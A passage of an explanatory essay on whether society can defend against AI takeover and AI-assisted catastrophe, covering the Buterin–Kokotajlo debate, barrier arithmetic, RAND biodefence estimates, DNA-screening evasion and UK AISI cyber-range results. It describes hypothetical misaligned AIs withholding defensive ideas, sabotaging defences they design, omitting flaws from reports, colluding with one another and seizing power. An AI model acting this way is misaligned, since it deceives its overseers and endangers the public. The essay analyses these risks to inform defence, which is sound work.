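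Buterin thinks these defences don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already in a comfortable position. He admits that his biological argument doesn't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, and that his whole case depends on three conditions: the AI doesn't already control all the local security forces, it can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, and people still want to defend themselves.

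Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, agreed with much of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in the story, and he grants that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular strategy by preparing carefully. But no such company exists in the scenario. The leading AIs are all misaligned, and they have absorbed their competitors or driven them out of business. The AIs planning the attack would therefore also design the filters, bug-finders and loyal assistants, and could leave out whatever might stop them. Kokotajlo also thinks that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, so careful companies would tend to be behind. With a six-month lead, the misaligned AI might think of a strategy that the trustworthy one had missed.

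In the comments, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected to Buterin's whole approach. He argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan we can think of, so showing that three known plans might fail isn't very reassuring. He also thought that hundreds of AI companies wouldn't necessarily be safer than a few, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

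Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, was more hopeful. He pointed out that a takeover by force needs factories and robots that would take years to build, so a trustworthy AI that was six months behind could still arrive in time to help. This makes it much more valuable for even one company to solve alignment, and it is a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

Davidson also suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. The company asks the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts propose a great idea that the AI left out, this is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train the AI to stop withholding such ideas. Kokotajlo doubted that employees would ever agree on what the omission meant, because the AI could run plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered.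 Lukas Finnveden, who has written about coups with Davidson, thought the test would have a substantial effect if everybody at the company took it seriously. Kokotajlo accepted that, but he had been imagining a company where a few junior staff were suspicious and their bosses trusted the AI. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't make the effort.

The test seems most useful for defences that experts understand well, such as filters. It can't show whether an AI is withholding an idea no expert would have had, and a defence against an unlisted route might well depend on such an idea.

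Davidson and Finnveden also disagreed about whether misaligned AIs would stick together. Davidson asked why one AI wouldn't inform on the others for a reward, since people can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden thought people were unlikely to offer enough, and that once AIs were far more capable than us, we might be unable to judge which of them was telling the truth.

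Buterin and Kokotajlo mostly agree about what would happen if one developer got far ahead and what would happen if competitors stayed close. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, and in the 2024 interview he said that whoever first discovered some "magic leap" might take over everything. They differ on whether competitors will stay close enough to check each other. Buterin thinks people can influence this and wants policies that spread the technology, whereas Kokotajlo expects power to concentrate unless governments coordinate to prevent it.

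### What extra barriers can achieve

A made-up example shows what happens when defenders keep hardening a known route. Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers, such as an AI model that refuses to help, a supplier that screens orders, and the police. Each barrier stops 90% of attempts, independently of the others. A single attempt then has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% chance of succeeding. Across 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

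Now suppose the attacker also has a 5% chance of finding an unlisted route that avoids every barrier. The total rises to about 9.6%.

| Barriers on the known route | Chance that the known route works | Total, with a 5% chance of an unlisted route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5.05% |

The third barrier lowers the total chance of catastrophe by 33 percentage points, the fourth by four, and the fifth by less than half a point. The total never falls below 5%, however many more barriers the defenders add. After the fourth, they would do better to spend their money on reducing the chance of an unlisted route.

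The same arithmetic explains why hardening seems unsatisfying to people who think catastrophe by an unlisted route is likely. If the chance of that were 50%, a fourth barrier would lower the total risk only from 52% to 50%, but if the chance were 0.1%, the fourth barrier would remove most of the remaining risk.

Real barriers often fail together. Suppose each of the three barriers still stops 90% of attempts overall, but one attempt in 100 uses something that defeats all three at once, such as a corrupt official who can approve the order and call off the police. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds rises from 4.9%, if the barriers fail independently, to about 42%, before counting unlisted routes. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would lower it only to about 40%. Removing the shared weakness would help much more, so a defender should ask what could defeat several barriers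 together as well as how strong each one is.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), describes this problem in air filters. A good filter stops 99.99% of particles of a certain size. Engineers usually assume that a second filter stops 99.99% of what the first one missed, so that only one particle in 100 million gets through both. But research at Los Alamos in the 1970s suggested that added filters catch a smaller share of what reaches them, perhaps because the particles that escape one filter are the kind that filters are bad at catching. If the second filter caught only 99% of the remainder, one particle in a million would get through, or 100 times as many. Buterin's 18-fold reduction similarly assumes that each measure works just as well on the infections the others miss. If people who test positive stay at home and infect mostly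 their families, filters in offices won't cut those remaining infections fourfold.

Correlation between attempts can help the defender. If all 50 attempts repeat the same plan, and a plan that fails once always fails, the overall chance of success stays at 0.1%. An attacker who learns from each failure would have a better chance.

The 5% also depends on the barriers. An attacker who finds the usual route blocked has more reason to look for another, as attackers did after airports installed metal detectors. An AI that is unusually good at beating the barriers is probably also unusually good at finding ways around them.

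### Defences that work whatever the cause

Defenders can reduce the 5% without knowing the unlisted routes, because some defences work against a kind of damage rather than a particular plan.

| Named threat | Defence against that threat | Defence that works whatever the cause | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known virus | A vaccine | Masks and clean indoor air | A disease that spreads by food, water or insects |
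| A known software bug | A patch | Verified software | A mistake in the description of what the software should do |
| A known crop disease | Resistant seeds | Food reserves | A shortage that outlasts them |

To verify software, a programmer writes a precise description of what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it. The proof rules out whole classes of bugs, including those nobody has discovered. It can't rule out an attack that exploits something the description leaves out, like the timing of the answers from Arbital's password machine. Food reserves help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease that nobody has listed. The world's grain reserves usually equal about 30% of a year's consumption, so they would last less than four months without a harvest unless people ate less or fed less to animals.

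*The four pillars*, a post about biological weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for general defences because a creative attacker has too many options. The Soviet weapons programme, for instance, engineered a strain of plague to resist more than 15 kinds of antibiotics, so a stockpile of the usual drugs would have helped little. The post recommends protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, detection systems that aren't limited to specific pathogens, and medicines that scientists can develop quickly after an attack begins.

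In its reasoning about protective equipment, *The four pillars* lists the ways a pathogen can enter a human body, such as by breathing, by swallowing and through breaks in the skin, rather than trying to list every pathogen. There are only a few of these, and we know them from anatomy, so the list doesn't depend on anyone's ability to imagine an attack. In attack-graph terms, the entrances to the body are a small cut set. A mask and suit that covered all of them would stop an engineered pathogen the wearer had never heard of, provided the wearer put them on in time. They wouldn't protect crops or prevent a takeover that didn't need a pathogen.

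Suppose general defences would stop half the unlisted routes in the earlier example. With four barriers on the known route, these defences would reduce the total risk from 5.5% to about 3%. Adding more barriers to the known route could not reduce it that far.

Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down the wolves. He prefers it partly because finding every attacker requires surveillance of everyone, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system. Kokotajlo disagrees with making it a rule. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it wouldn't be practical for everyone to wear body armour all the time. His argument is fair for bullets but weaker for germs, because an air filter in a building protects everyone inside without any effort on their part, and it is useful every winter even if nobody ever attacks.

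### What it would take to protect a country

Patel and colleagues tried to estimate how much physical protection the United States would need against three extreme kinds of pathogen. They sorted the pathogens by which defence each would defeat, so they didn't have to predict what an attacker would make. They assumed that every infection is fatal and that the government and the public respond almost perfectly. The aim was to keep at least half of the 16 million "vital workers" who run water, power, food, hospitals and other essential services free of infection.

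| Scenario | What makes it hard | Main defence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | It spreads before a vaccine is ready | Masks and air filters | $1.8 billion to buy |
| Silent | People infect others long before they feel ill | Genetic sequencing of nasal swabs and airport wastewater, plus the masks and filters | About $260 million a year for the sequencing |
| Saturating | It lives and multiplies outdoors | Sealed shelters and protective suits | No total; research comes first |

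In the fast scenario, a vaccine reaches everyone 130 days after the first death, an ambitious official target. But infections double every 3.43 days even under a strict lockdown, as they did in the Chinese province of Hubei after the authorities closed off Wuhan. If one worker is infected at the start, half the vital workers would have the disease by day 79.

The workers therefore need protection that doesn't depend on a vaccine. Patel and colleagues calculated that it would have to cut their exposure by a factor of 100,000. A good reusable mask might reduce what its wearer breathes in by a factor of 200. If an infected colleague's mask also reduces what they breathe out by a factor of 200, the combined factor is 40,000. Cleaning the air at 2.5 air changes an hour supplies the rest. Sixteen million masks at $50 each would cost $800 million, and ten million portable air filters at $100 each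 would cost $1 billion. The total is a little over $5 per American, and buying the equipment over several years might halve that. These figures exclude storage and replacement.

The masks might do much worse in practice. American regulators assume a factor of only ten for this type, which allows for people whose masks fit badly. If each person's mask provided a factor of ten, the combined factor would be 10 × 10 × 2.5 = 250, or 1/400 of the target. The calculation also assumes that nobody takes off a mask indoors at work, even to eat. But the calculation assumes an extremely infectious pathogen too, and weaker protection could still stop a less infectious one.

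In the silent scenario, nobody has symptoms for months, so there is no lockdown and infections double every 1.6 days. Half the vital workers would be infected after 44 days, before anyone knew the disease existed. The detection system would sequence the genetic material in 10,000 volunteers' nasal swabs each day, and in wastewater from planes at ten airports, to look for unfamiliar sequences that keep turning up. Patel and colleagues want it to raise the alarm before 1% of the population is infected. At that rate of growth, 1% becomes 50% in about nine days, so the government would need to have the masks in storage already.

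Other RAND work supports spending on detection. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. The 119 officials and specialists who took part ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to develop. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of detecting an unknown disease: watching for unusual symptoms, collecting data from wearable devices, and sampling the environment. Environmental sampling was fastest in the models, but it lost its advantage when a disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms.

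The saturating scenario is much harder to defend against. Patel and colleagues give mirror bacteria as a possible cause. The pathogen would be in the outdoor air, so the whole population would need clean air for at least a year, and vital workers would need to cut their exposure by a factor of about 100 million. The proposed shelters are sealed buildings that take in filtered air and keep the pressure slightly higher inside, so that any leaks go outwards. People would sleep and eat in tents inside them with a further layer of filtration. Anyone who went outside would need more protection than a filter mask can give, probably a sealed suit with its own air supply. The plan relies on stacked filters, so the doubts raised by the Los Alamos research matter a great deal. If the bacteria also killed crops, people could sterilise their stored food but couldn't easily replace the harvest.

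So general defences are far from a complete answer, even within biology. But the masks, filters and sequencing seem cheap for what they might prevent, and Patel and colleagues knew of no evidence that the United States had enough of the masks or the filters. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's challenge to those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI, since people often fail to build defences that they know how to build. If defence usually stayed ahead, Yudkowsky asked, why had nobody already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions that chatbots encourage?

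### DNA screening and the British test network

The screening that companies do before they make DNA to order is among the most important chokepoints in biology. Their software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer and found that many of the new versions escaped some of the screening programs. They told the suppliers before publishing. A software patch then restored most of the detection, but about 3% of the versions most likely to work still escaped.

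Both camps can find support in this. The screening depended on a list of known sequences, and a new tool produced dangerous-looking sequences too different from anything on it to be flagged. But defenders discovered the gap first and mostly repaired it within months. They didn't need to find a new chokepoint, because customers still had to order the DNA from a supplier. Nobody made the proteins, so we don't know how many would have been harmful. The patch works only at suppliers that use it, and some don't screen orders at all.

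The other test went worse for the defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets AI models attack them. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months, with help from a security company and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

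AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes something close to a small-scale test of whether defenders can list the routes. The network's builders had made a threat model of it and hadn't deliberately left a way in, but the AI models found ways in. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

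The conditions favoured the attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. A human team might have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours in the network. We can't tell how often the models would have succeeded without the mistake, although real companies make mistakes in their setups too.

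Results are more mixed in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, between 2 and 4.5 times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". So the best-protected systems may still be out of reach for GPT-6 Astra, but good ordinary practice can't be relied on to keep a network safe.

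Buterin could reply that defenders can use the same models. For $168, a company could have GPT-6.2 Astra attack its own network and then repair whatever it found, before criminals had access to anything as good. The company may not have long to do this. In its 2025 tests, the UK AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best ones, and it has since measured smaller gaps. Many hospitals and water companies take longer than that to replace old equipment. The plan also assumes that the model reports everything it finds. This is reasonable if the danger is a criminal with a similar model. If the danger is the model itself, it might leave out some flaws, and the company would have given it access to the network.

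### Whether to defend downstream or rely on the AI's goals

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, in the systems an attacker must still get past after the AI has helped. Their example is phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people with a convincing email. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, because the two may look the same. But an email provider can see who sent the message and how many other people received it, and a bank can see where the money is going. These defences also work when the criminal uses a model without safeguards, or no AI at all.

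Phishing defences improved through practice. Fraudsters send millions of emails, some succeed, the losses are bearable, and engineers improve the filters in response. But nobody can improve a defence against extinction or a permanent takeover by watching it fail. Kokotajlo's objection also applies here, since companies increasingly use AI to run the systems downstream.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will let AI become so powerful. They expect it to spread through the economy over decades, like electricity, which would give institutions time to adapt and keep control. They may be right about hospitals and courts. In cybersecurity, however, AI took about eight months to go from first beating a weakly defended practice network to beating a hardened one every time.

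The opposite view is that the AI's goals matter most. Kokotajlo thinks the world might cope with misaligned AIs as long as they weren't the most powerful ones, and that the best strategy is therefore to make sure the most powerful AIs are always trustworthy. If those AIs have no wish to harm anyone, nobody needs to know which routes they could have taken, and gaps in the list matter only for human attackers and weaker AIs.

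Nobody can yet check an AI's goals reliably, and people who rely on those goals alone have no other protection if they turn out to be wrong. Buterin worries that a race to build one dominant, well-behaved AI would remove the competitors and local defences that might have contained it. An AI that faithfully serves its owner also doesn't protect against an owner who wants to seize power.

Even someone who accepts both objections has to decide where to spend money. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most powerful AI will attempt a takeover. If downstream defences would stop a third of such attempts, they reduce the risk of a successful takeover to 6.7%. If the AI is so capable that they would stop only one attempt in 50, they reduce it to 9.8%, and halving the chance that the AI is misaligned would help far more. Hardening therefore helps most against human criminals and against AIs that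 are only somewhat better than we are at planning. While the strongest AIs are of that kind, hardening may also give us time to work on the AIs' goals.

The sabotage problem is also a reason to start early. A misaligned AI could weaken defences that it designs or builds, but it can't have tampered with masks that people designed, tested and stockpiled before it existed. Physical defences like these should also stay useful for longer than a secure network. An air filter will catch the same particles in 2030 as it does now, however much AI improves. But a more capable AI might choose an attack that doesn't go through the air.
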